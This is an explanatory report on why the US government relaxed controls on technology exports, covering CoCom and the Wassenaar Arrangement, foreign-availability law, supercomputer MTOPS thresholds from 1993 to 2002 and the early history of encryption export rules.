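# Historical relaxation of technology access controls and what drove it

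## What technology access controls are and why they might be loosened

An access control is a government restriction on who may buy or use a powerful technology, or on how well the version available to the public works. The restriction can be legal, such as a rule that companies need permission to sell a computer abroad, or technical, such as the US military's degrading of the GPS signal that civilians received. Relaxation means any loosening of a control, including a higher performance limit, a wider exemption, a move to milder rules or outright repeal. Since the 1970s the US government has relaxed controls on supercomputers, encryption, commercial satellites, GPS accuracy, satellite images, research with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and AI chips. Its reasons for doing so can help predict how long a new control is likely to last.

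### Licences, lists and thresholds

Most of these restrictions were export controls. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer abroad. In the United States, a company that wants to export a controlled commercial item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. One example is technology for the "hot section" of a jet engine, the part that has to withstand burning gas. A company needs a licence to send this technology anywhere except Canada, and officials judge each application individually (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the President.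 Under the 2018 statute, releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export (U.S. Code, 2019, *Export Control Reform*).

The rules for an item depend on which list it is on. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers items that are military in character, under strict regulations known as ITAR. BIS runs the Commerce Control List, which mainly covers dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, and its rules are milder and more flexible. In the mid-1990s, encryption products could fall under either list, so a company selling office software could be subject to the same regulations as an arms manufacturer. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the Munitions List unless the State Department transferred them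 to Commerce. The key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need.

Moving an item from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's can loosen restrictions substantially, even though the item stays controlled. The Obama administration moved many less sensitive military parts and components to the Commerce list. Fergusson and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56.2% while BIS's rose by 54.6%, and the combined total fell from 104,133 to 71,294.

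Part of that drop came from a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence if the exporter meets stated conditions. This exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers certain items going to low-risk countries. The exporter tells the buyer how the US government classifies the item, and the buyer supplies a statement agreeing to the conditions.

A control threshold is the level of performance above which a licence or other duty applies. For example, an encryption product with a 56-bit key was above the 40-bit line, while one with a 40-bit key was not. For computers, the US government measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). As ordinary office computers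 became faster, any fixed threshold would have covered more of them each year. A government that wants to control only the most powerful machines has to keep raising the threshold, so a higher threshold may not reflect a change of policy.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

A control by one country does little if its allies sell the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had seventeen members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes an informal "gentlemen's agreement" whose members met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, which each government then enforced through its own laws. There were three lists, for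 munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. According to a CIA paper on the committee, members argued mostly about the industrial list because it held the dual-use items.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the East could ask the others for an exception. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted. The United States was stricter than its partners throughout. It controlled many items that CoCom did not and, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, was the only member to control re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

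Scholars still disagree about how much CoCom held back Soviet weapons, but there is little doubt that it ended because its target, the Soviet Union, dissolved in December 1991. According to the official history published by the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, members recognised that an East-West focus was no longer the right basis for export controls. They agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to close CoCom, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. In the meantime they kept using its lists as a basis for their national controls.

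The Wassenaar Arrangement was founded in July 1996 by 33 countries, including Russia. Its members keep a common control list and exchange information about their exports, but the arrangement names no target countries, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the arrangement, unlike CoCom, could not veto an export.

As a result, the United States no longer needed its allies' consent to sell, and it could no longer block their sales. All the export relaxations of the 1990s took place in this setting, so the end of the Cold War is plausibly part of the explanation for each of them. But because it was common to all the cases, it cannot explain why some controls were relaxed years before others.

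### Foreign availability

Exporters object to controls when customers can buy the same thing elsewhere. US law calls this foreign availability, the supply of a comparable item from sources that the controlling government cannot restrict. Congress has directed officials to consider it since the Export Administration Act of 1969. By then American firms were complaining that they were losing business to European and Japanese rivals because US rules were stricter than CoCom's. The Act still let the President control goods that other countries sold, but the administration had to report its reasons to Congress.

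In 1977 Congress reversed the presumption, directing the President not to control such goods unless national security required it, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the congressional audit agency. A 1988 amendment barred unilateral national security controls on anything with foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The 2018 statute is weaker. It requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing foreign supply, and states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective.

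The working definition is in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and it has four parts:

- the item comes from a source outside US jurisdiction;
- the country in question can actually get it;
- its quality is comparable to that of the controlled item;
- there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective, which for a country such as Russia or China means enough to meet its military needs.

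If the Secretary of Commerce finds that all four conditions are met, the national security control is lifted unless the President overrides the finding. A President who overrides it must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to cut off the supply. The procedure covers only national security controls, and it does not require a review for encryption products that moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996. A software company therefore could not force a review by pointing to a foreign rival's product.

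The comparable quality criterion is awkward because, read strictly, it allows controls to be relaxed only after much of the commercial damage has happened. At a 1969 House hearing quoted by Fergusson and colleagues, officials were said to treat a clear quality advantage in the American product as grounds for refusing a licence. Companies replied that this advantage was what won them the order, and that waiting for rivals to catch up would shut them out of the market.

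In practice the procedure was slow. GAO found that by July 1987 Commerce had begun 35 assessments and finished nine, taking 16 months on average where the law envisaged 90 days. Two of the nine led to the decontrol of automatic wafer saws (used in making chips) and a type of infrared laser detector. In three more, Commerce concluded that the existing rules had never required a licence, and in the other four it found no foreign availability. The need for allied consent under CoCom could add further delay. Commerce freed sales of wafer saws within the West six days after publishing its finding in July 1986, but sales to the Soviet bloc had to wait until March 1987.

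### Five possible drivers

At least five things could lead a government to relax a control. Telling them apart requires knowing when the rule changed relative to the supposed cause, what reason officials gave, whether the fact they relied on was true at the time, and who objected.

Defensive maturity means that people can counter or withstand misuse of a technology without the access control. For example, a vaccine already in wide use would weaken the case for restricting work on the disease it prevents. Evidence that defensive maturity drove a relaxation would include a defence that worked before the rule changed, officials who cited it, and agreement from the agency that would have to deal with the misuse. It counts against this explanation if the defence was still being developed, or if the government loosened its rules just as quickly for items against which nobody had a defence.

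Officials may also loosen a control because new evidence shows that the danger was smaller than they had feared, whether or not anyone could defend against it. This is easy to confuse with an improvement in defenses, since both leave officials less worried. If new evidence was the reason, the experiments or accident data should predate the decision, and ideally they should have changed the minds of some people who had wanted the control. If the risk estimates did not change and only the committee's membership did, the reason was something else.

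Diffusion means that an item has spread too widely for a control to work, though it may be as dangerous as ever. The item may be available from foreign suppliers or sold in a mass market at home. A chip sold in every electronics shop is hard to keep from a determined foreign buyer even if no foreign company makes it. Both kinds of supply affect controllability, which is whether a government can in practice keep an item from the buyers it has in mind, given the item's size and price, how many exist and who sells them. Good evidence for diffusion includes named products and the quantities on sale before the rule changed. An official claim of foreign supply that nobody can match to an actual product is evidence against it. Forecasts are harder to judge, because a government may act on a reasonable expectation that rivals will catch up within two years, and the rivals may then fail to do so.

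Industry pressure is the easiest driver to find but probably the hardest to weigh, because companies also lobby against controls that survive. It looks like a more convincing explanation when the government grants roughly what companies asked for, soon after they asked, over the objections of its own security officials. Years of lobbying without result count against it, and Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes one such case. In 1987 a National Academies panel reported that about $62 billion of US exports had needed licences in 1985, roughly 40% of all manufactured exports, and a consultant to the panel estimated that controls had cost the economy about $9.3 billion that year. Two months later, news broke that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had illegally sold the Soviet Union an advanced machine tool. Members of Congress smashed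 Toshiba products with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol, and serious talk of liberalisation stopped for the rest of the Reagan administration.

The last driver is a changed threat or a diplomatic aim. The technology may be as dangerous and scarce as before, but the government sees the buyer differently or wants something from it. The Nixon administration offered the Soviet Union partial relaxation as leverage for better behaviour. President Carter stopped licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. When this driver is at work, controls should loosen or tighten for each country as relations with it improve or worsen. A relaxation that applied equally to allies and adversaries would suggest a different driver.

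### Stated reasons and combined causes

Officials tend to justify loosening a control with reasons that the law recognises. Once Congress had made foreign availability a ground for decontrol, anyone who wanted a control removed had a motive to argue that foreigners sold the item, whatever their real reason. According to GAO, Commerce had decided six cases on the evidence by July 1987 and found no foreign availability in four of them. The sample is small, and Commerce published more positive findings later that year, but it is reason enough to look for the foreign product before accepting the explanation.

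The same problem arose later with computers. From 1998 the executive branch raised the MTOPS threshold several times, arguing that comparable machines were widely available abroad. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that many in Congress thought the notices did not clearly assess how the changes would affect national security. The justification may well have been correct, but its presence in an official notice shows only what the administration was prepared to defend in public.

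Commerce officials told GAO that the Defense Department often disputed findings of foreign availability but had never disputed a finding that there was none. An objection from Defense is therefore weak evidence that a relaxation was unsound, but its agreement is good evidence that a relaxation was sound. Support from Commerce deserves similar caution, since promoting exports is also part of its job.

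Drivers can also be necessary without being sufficient. In 1987 industry had its figures and Congress had been writing foreign availability into law for a decade, yet policy barely changed. Wallerstein and Snyder concluded that Congress could not force fundamental change without political will in the executive branch, and they saw the upheavals of 1989 and 1990 in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union as the point at which Washington had to choose. Around that time, a British Foreign Office official told a visiting National Academies delegation that the Soviet threat had changed by an amount that was hard to measure, and that CoCom would have to identify the technologies it both should and could control if it was to stay credible with British business. The remark combines a changed threat, doubt about controllability and pressure from industry, and singling out one as the cause would be artificial.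 A better test is to ask, for each driver, whether the control would have loosened as much, and at the same time, without it. Often one driver pushes toward loosening for years before another determines when it happens.

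## Supercomputer export thresholds, 1993 to 2006

By GAO's count, US presidents changed the export rules for high-performance computers seven times between 1993 and 2002. Over that period the control threshold rose almost a thousandfold. Each time, officials gave much the same reason, that computers this powerful were sold worldwide and no government could keep track of them. GAO examined that reasoning in 1998, 2000 and 2002, and each time found the evidence thin.

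### What MTOPS measured

From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of roughly the ten fastest computers, which they listed by name. The Commerce Department published no rule and settled the terms of each sale informally with the few American manufacturers, who came to think its decisions arbitrary. By late 1990 several European firms, which had not signed any agreement, seemed ready to enter the market. In June 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). Any computer that reached the threshold counted as a supercomputer, and many foreign buyers had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of the machine's activity records.

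The number came from a formula called composite theoretical performance, which CoCom had adopted in 1990. It takes how fast each processing element can carry out operations, adjusts for the length of the numbers the element handles, and combines the results into one figure for the whole machine. The formula uses only the hardware's specifications, so the result doesn't depend on the software the owner runs. This also makes the rating less accurate, because a computer whose processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory will fall well short of it. According to GAO, experts from government, industry and universities concluded in December 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

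### The thresholds, step by step

Before September 1993, exporters faced two thresholds. For most destinations, they needed a licence for any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, roughly the power of a $1,000 home computer with an Intel 486 chip. Stricter supercomputer rules began at 195 MTOPS, and office workstations had begun to exceed that limit. When President Clinton visited the workstation company Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the firm's new models exceeded it.

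That September the administration proposed 500 and 2,000 instead. The higher figure needed Japan's agreement, but the Japanese government objected to the United States acting alone and would accept only 1,500. The new levels took effect in February 1994.

In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan, Canada and other close partners) needed no licence at any speed. Tier 2, which covered most of South America and much of Asia and Africa, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4 countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy essentially nothing. Most of the political argument concerned Tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Sales to Tier 3 needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for all others. McLoughlin and Fergusson record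 the later steps for this tier, which complete the table below.

| Date | Scope | Lower threshold (MTOPS) | Higher threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | Most destinations; supercomputers | 12.5 | 195 |
| February 1994 | Most destinations; supercomputers | 500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: military buyers; civilian buyers | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: military buyers; civilian buyers | 6,500 (from early 2000) | 12,300 |
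| February 2000 | Tier 3: military buyers; civilian buyers | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: all buyers | none | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier 3: all buyers | none | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: all buyers | none | 190,000 |

Exporting a computer above a threshold usually meant paperwork and delay. GAO found that in fiscal year 1995 Commerce approved 395 licence applications for high-performance computers and denied one, while exporters withdrew the rest. These figures probably understate how much the rule restricted sales, because firms may not have bothered to apply for sales they expected to lose. After the 1996 change, approvals fell to 42 in fiscal year 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997 American manufacturers shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

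### The Stanford study of 1995

The 1996 thresholds leaned heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months to do it. They argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if three premises hold:

- some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and weaker machines cannot solve them or can solve them only badly;
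- some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems;
- the computers have features that allow governments to control them.

A control has no purpose unless the first two premises hold, and it cannot work unless the third also holds. The study turned these premises into a numerical range of possible thresholds. If that range were empty, no threshold would be worth having.

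The bottom of the range is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control or that countries of concern already have. Goodman and colleagues put this lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They based this on how firms made and sold the machines. A traditional supercomputer was large and rare, and it came directly from a manufacturer whose engineers had to install it. A multiprocessor workstation was small enough to move easily. Its maker often sold it through dealers and so did not always know where it ended up, and the owner could make it faster by adding processor boards. They allowed up to two years from a product's launch for sales to reach the point where nobody could trace the machines.

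The upper bound depends on what armed forces need. The researchers asked people who ran military applications for the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. One group of tasks, in weapons research and development, started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included battlefield surveillance, military weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A threshold above 7,000 would allow the export of computers needed for some of this work.

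The range tends to close because the best uncontrollable computer keeps improving, while the computing power that a given task requires tends to fall as programmers find better methods. For example, the designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, which by 1995 was far below the level that Goodman and colleagues thought anyone could control. They guessed that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines, or would be by 2000. Only new and more demanding applications could keep the range open.

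The study recommended a review at least every twelve months and a threshold near either the lower or upper bound, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be. The administration chose 7,000, the upper bound, for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 2,000, less than half the level the study considered controllable, for military buyers. Officials could neither explain the 2,000 figure to GAO nor produce documents showing how they had reached it. They may have wanted legal control over sales to known weapons laboratories even if they could not police every dealer, though this is speculation.

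GAO found no data or analysis in the study to support its claim that machines below a certain level were uncontrollable. For instance, the study treated the number of units sold as a warning sign, but suggested that tracking might become difficult anywhere between 200 units and several thousand. It claimed that the cost of preventing leaks had become intolerable but did not estimate it. It also described only American military uses, though its sponsors had asked what countries of concern could do with the machines. The principal author told GAO that the government did not collect enough information to answer that question.

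These are serious gaps in a document that the executive branch cited repeatedly. The bounds are best read as informed estimates, and the upper one reflects the Pentagon's habits more than China's or Russia's. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, was more pessimistic about controls, judging them still viable but much weaker than before because few applications satisfied all three premises at once.

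### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The Stanford framework leads to a simple formula for the life of a threshold. Suppose the best uncontrollable computer performs at *c* today, and that this figure doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it will have reached *c* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A threshold *T* stops being enforceable when the two are equal:

*c* × 2^(*t*/*d*) = *T*, which gives *t* = *d* × log2(*T*/*c*).

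Because of the logarithm, doubling the threshold keeps it current for only *d* more months, however high it already is. A threshold set exactly at the lower bound is out of date on the day it takes effect.

Goodman and colleagues' forecasts imply that the performance level below which computer exports could not be controlled would double every 24 to 30 months. At that rate, it would have risen from 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995 to the civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS in 15 to 19 months, around the end of 1996. The government kept that threshold until July 1999, so by the study's forecast it covered uncontrollable computers for about two and a half years.

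Running the formula backwards gives the doubling time of the threshold itself. The threshold rose from 7,000 to 190,000, a 27-fold increase, or 4.76 doublings. The administration announced the first figure in October 1995 and the second 75 months later, in January 2002, so the threshold doubled every 15.8 months on average, or every 15.4 months counting from the dates when the rules took effect. Engineers' usual rule of thumb for chips was a doubling every 18 months, which would have raised the threshold to about 112,000 over six years.

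The pace varied widely around this average. The civilian threshold less than doubled in the three and a half years to July 1999, then doubled almost four times in the next 30 months, or once every seven to eight months. Chips did not start improving several times faster in 1999, so their progress cannot explain the timing. Events in Russia, China and Congress during this period explain a large part of it.

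### Sarov, Changsha and the 1997 law

The US government had refused several times to approve computers for Russian nuclear work. Russia then obtained IBM machines without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, now Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 machines and GAO counts 17. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiation it settled for their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in Sarov, which opened in October 1999.

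The Chinese case began in 1997, when a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. The machine went back to the United States that November.

Both sales broke even the relaxed rules, so a lower threshold would not necessarily have prevented them. A more important factor was that, since 1996, exporters themselves had decided whether a buyer was civilian or military, and therefore whether they needed a licence. Some government and industry officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to judge this, especially in China. The Changsha sale also supports part of the Stanford argument, since a machine that passes through dealers is hard to track.

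Congress reacted in November 1997 with a provision in the annual defence authorisation act. An exporter now had to tell Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to verify every such machine after delivery. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. The law did not change the 7,000 MTOPS licence threshold, so it only partly reversed the 1996 relaxation.

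The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* attributes this law's reversal of policy to reports of American machines at Russian and Chinese military research sites. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the law was partly a response to the Cox Committee, the House inquiry best known for its findings on satellite technology and China. That cannot be right, because the House created the committee in 1998, after the law passed.

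The new checks were weaker in practice than on paper. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not how its owner was using it. China allowed no inspections until 1998 and then dictated when they took place. By January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks.

The diversions did, however, make relaxation politically risky for a while. Observers had expected the thresholds to change from the beginning of 1999, but the administration delayed to avoid partisan attacks. It acted on 1 July, little more than a month after the Cox Committee accused China of exploiting the 1996 rules to advance its nuclear weapons programme. By then the computer industry had won over leading Republicans, and Representative Cox himself spoke of the need to help American manufacturers.

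The Defense Department helped shape the 1999 rules. Deputy Secretary John Hamre said the department had insisted on separate limits for military buyers and had refused any formula that would raise the limits automatically. He said all of its concerns had been met. The department's agreement is some evidence that the rules were defensible. The separate limits lasted only until August 2000.

### Foreign rivals and American machines abroad

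In 1998, GAO found little evidence that foreign companies were selling comparable computers to Tier 3 countries such as China and Russia, which would have strengthened the case for relaxing controls. It identified three Japanese firms that competed with American ones worldwide. Two reported no Tier 3 sales, and the third gave figures only by region. A German firm had made several sales to Tier 3 countries, and a British firm had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had their own export controls. American exporters told GAO that they had not lost any Tier 3 sales to foreign vendors. Their answer is especially credible because they wanted looser rules and had every reason to report lost sales.

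Tier 3 countries were not close to supplying themselves either. US officials believed China's own machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, though China claimed 13,000 for its latest model. One Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000. The Indian Weather Bureau had installed an American Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists away from it. Goodman and colleagues report, however, that frustration with such conditions, and with the price of foreign supercomputers, pushed Indian institutes to build their own from commercial chips.

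The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market, and that GAO should have asked whether computers were available worldwide, regardless of who made them. It justified the 1996 decision by citing rapid technical change, wide availability, limited controllability, and the limited number of military uses that required fast computers. GAO answered that the law still mentioned foreign availability, and that Commerce's own annual report had called it the key to setting control levels.

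Commerce had the stronger conceptual argument. The institute in Changsha did not need a Japanese supplier when a dealer in Hong Kong could sell it an American machine, and European governments told GAO that they did not enforce US restrictions on reselling unlicensed American computers. But Commerce gave GAO no evidence, when asked, for its claim that the installed base was in the tens of thousands or even millions. For its claim that a number of foreign manufacturers competed with American ones, it cited only studies from 1995. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Each relaxation puts more machines abroad, which can then be used to justify further relaxation.

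Officials relaxed the rules before the government had finished studying the danger, and the record contains no evidence that they did so because they had learned it was small. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear uses in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds rose. It concluded that high-performance computers could help China's weapons programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear testing. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, could make better use of machines in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range. A country building its first crude bomb needed only personal computers. The Defense Department's parallel study of other military uses was still unfinished in September 1998.

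There is no sign that defences had matured either. In 2000 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out what countermeasures it might need against better-equipped adversaries. Commerce answered that the best countermeasure was to make sure the American military kept its access to good computers. That might keep the military ahead, but it would not protect against a warhead designed on an exported machine.

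### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network, with software that divides a problem among them. Each computer can fall below the threshold even if the whole cluster is far above it, so the buyer needs no licence. In May 1999 Commerce's technical advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, confirmed this in February 2000. Six months later the administration set the Tier 3 threshold at 28,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

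A cluster's 70,000 MTOPS rating is an uncertain guide to how useful it was to a weapons designer. Livermore's analysts estimated that such clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best commercial parallel computers. Networking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Programming a cluster was no harder than programming most other parallel computers, and universities around the world taught the necessary skills. Running one was harder because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though countries with plenty of inexpensive skilled labour might not mind. Some problems are also hard to split up and still need a single fast machine. Industry experts put the market for such specialised computers at around 300 a year, few enough that controlling them might have been practical.

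The Defense offices responsible for science and for technology security policy thought that countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, which would make all controls on these computers pointless. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration disagreed, and thought that those countries still faced serious obstacles. A Defense analysis of October 2001 agreed with these two agencies and warned against using clusters to justify removing controls on every class of machine.

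Clustering was probably the best technical argument for relaxation, but it did not determine the thresholds of 2000. The President discussed it in his reports to Congress but did not mention that clusters had already passed the proposed limit. Mentioning this would have raised an awkward question about why the threshold existed at all. Officials set the figure of 28,000 MTOPS slightly above an industry forecast for single machines, which predicted that computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2001.

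The law also required the President to describe every significant military use of computers at the new level. GAO counted 22 such uses in the August 2000 report, though a government-sponsored study listed 172.

### The case for 190,000

The January 2002 increase was also based on a forecast. Intel was launching its Itanium chip, rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them would approach 190,000. In a December 2001 report, the President named ten companies and stated that such servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make them, because they saw too little software and too small a market. A market research firm had recorded no shipments of these servers in the first quarter of 2002.

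The forecast came from the computer industry. Officials confirmed to GAO that the change was prompted by a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations. One of the coalition's two chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs. Commerce did not formally assess foreign supply. Its officials said that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

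Commercial pressure at this level was also slight. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year. According to Defense, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of its computing needs. The State Department took the 98 percent figure as a sign that the threshold no longer protected much, but GAO saw it as a reason to study the security effects before raising the threshold. The law required such a study, and the President's report had not included one.

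Commerce rejected GAO's conclusions. It said the administration had consulted the relevant agencies, its technical advisers and foreign partners. It conceded that the market for the big servers had developed more slowly than expected, but argued that the report's real premise was the mass production of the Itanium chip and the ease of clustering computers. It quoted GAO's own 2000 finding that controls on individual machines were ineffective. It also noted that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. The European Union had proposed abolishing the MTOPS limit, and the United States had refused, partly because the 1997 law required the limit.

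The State Department was blunter, accepting that the analysis had gaps but holding that governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from central mainframes to networks of generally available workstations. Weapons design did not need instant answers, so a laboratory without a large machine could do most of the same work a little more slowly. This defence of the decision is stronger than the one the President sent to Congress. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and took more effort to use, and that the new threshold let anyone who could buy a large machine avoid these drawbacks.

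The agencies did agree that MTOPS was no longer useful. The rating depended almost entirely on a chip's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members approved a replacement called adjusted peak performance, which measures how fast a computer can add and multiply long decimal numbers, as scientific simulations mostly do. The result is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of such operations per second with an adjustment factor. US rules switched to the new measure in 2006, and later thresholds use the same unit. The measure still gave a single number for a single machine, so it did not solve the problem of clusters.

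### How much was lobbying?

The companies' influence is clearest in 1993, when the chief executives of 13 large computer firms took turns visiting Washington for six weeks. After the chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the issue over lunch, President Clinton sent aides a note telling them to be bolder. According to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), the levels he then announced, 500 and 2,000, were exactly what the lobbyists had sought. The immediate changes freed an estimated $24 billion of exports from licensing.

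Industry did not always get the looser controls it wanted. Japan cut the 2,000 threshold to 1,500, Congress imposed new requirements in 1997, and the Pentagon kept separate limits for military buyers in 1999. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions, even though the Clinton administration had recommended repeal as it left office. Wagner notes in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* that the administration would have preferred to drop most hardware controls. The next administration was also sympathetic. Colin Powell, the incoming Secretary of State, told senators in January 2001 that if Americans did not sell these computers, somebody else would. GAO's 1998 findings give that claim little support.

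The mass-market supply of faster chips made some increase in the civilian threshold unavoidable, regardless of lobbying. Under the 1996 threshold, a machine with just two Itanium chips would have needed a licence in 2002. But the threshold rose further than faster chips required. In July 1999 the new civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS equalled about nine of the Pentium III chips then found in desktop computers, while the January 2002 limit equalled about 29 Itaniums. Had officials kept to nine of the latest chips, the 2002 threshold would have been about 60,000 MTOPS, below the 85,000 already in force. The last increase therefore loosened the controls beyond what was needed to keep pace with hardware, and the clearest cause on record is a request from the companies that stood to sell the machines.

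US computer sales to the restricted markets were modest by 2004. That year the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3 percent of its worldwide total. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled $35 million in fiscal year 2004.

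## Encryption exports, 1992 to 2000

Unlike a supercomputer, encryption software can leave the country on a floppy disk or over the internet. The US government still treated most of it as a munition until the end of 1996. Over the next four years, the government removed almost every limit on the strength of exported encryption. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had resisted such a change for years, but their parent departments, Justice and Defense, helped announce it in September 1999.

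### What a longer key does

Encryption scrambles a message using a method, which may be public, and a secret key, a string of ones and zeros. An attacker who finds no flaw in the method can still try every key, which is called a brute-force search. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* mentions a 40-bit key that was broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997. At that speed, longer keys would have taken the following times to break.

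| Key length | Possible keys | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 26 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^23 years |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, an attacker gains only one bit of key length in that time. An attacker who can break 40-bit keys therefore needs 24 years of progress to break 56-bit keys as quickly, and another 108 years to reach 128 bits. As computers got faster, a fixed MTOPS threshold caught more products each year, while a fixed limit on key length left the permitted encryption easier to break.

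### The munitions rules and the Clipper chip

In 1977 the federal government adopted the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) for civilian use. IBM had designed the cipher with a 128-bit key and reportedly shortened the key after discussions with the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Anyone could use DES inside the United States, but the State Department generally let companies export it only to banks and American-owned subsidiaries. In 1992 software publishers reached an arrangement with the government that allowed mass-market programs with 40-bit keys to be exported after a short review.

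*Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, by the export lawyers Altman and McGlone, describes how the system worked in 1996. The State Department relied almost entirely on NSA to decide which products needed a licence. It made exceptions for certain uses, such as cash machines and pay television, but not for products that foreigners already sold. An engineer who flew abroad with a disk of controlled encryption software could be breaking the law.

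No law limited encryption at home, so export licensing was the NSA's only effective way to limit the strength of encryption used overseas. Most software companies did not want to pay for both a strong domestic version and a weak foreign one, so the exportable version also influenced what Americans could buy.

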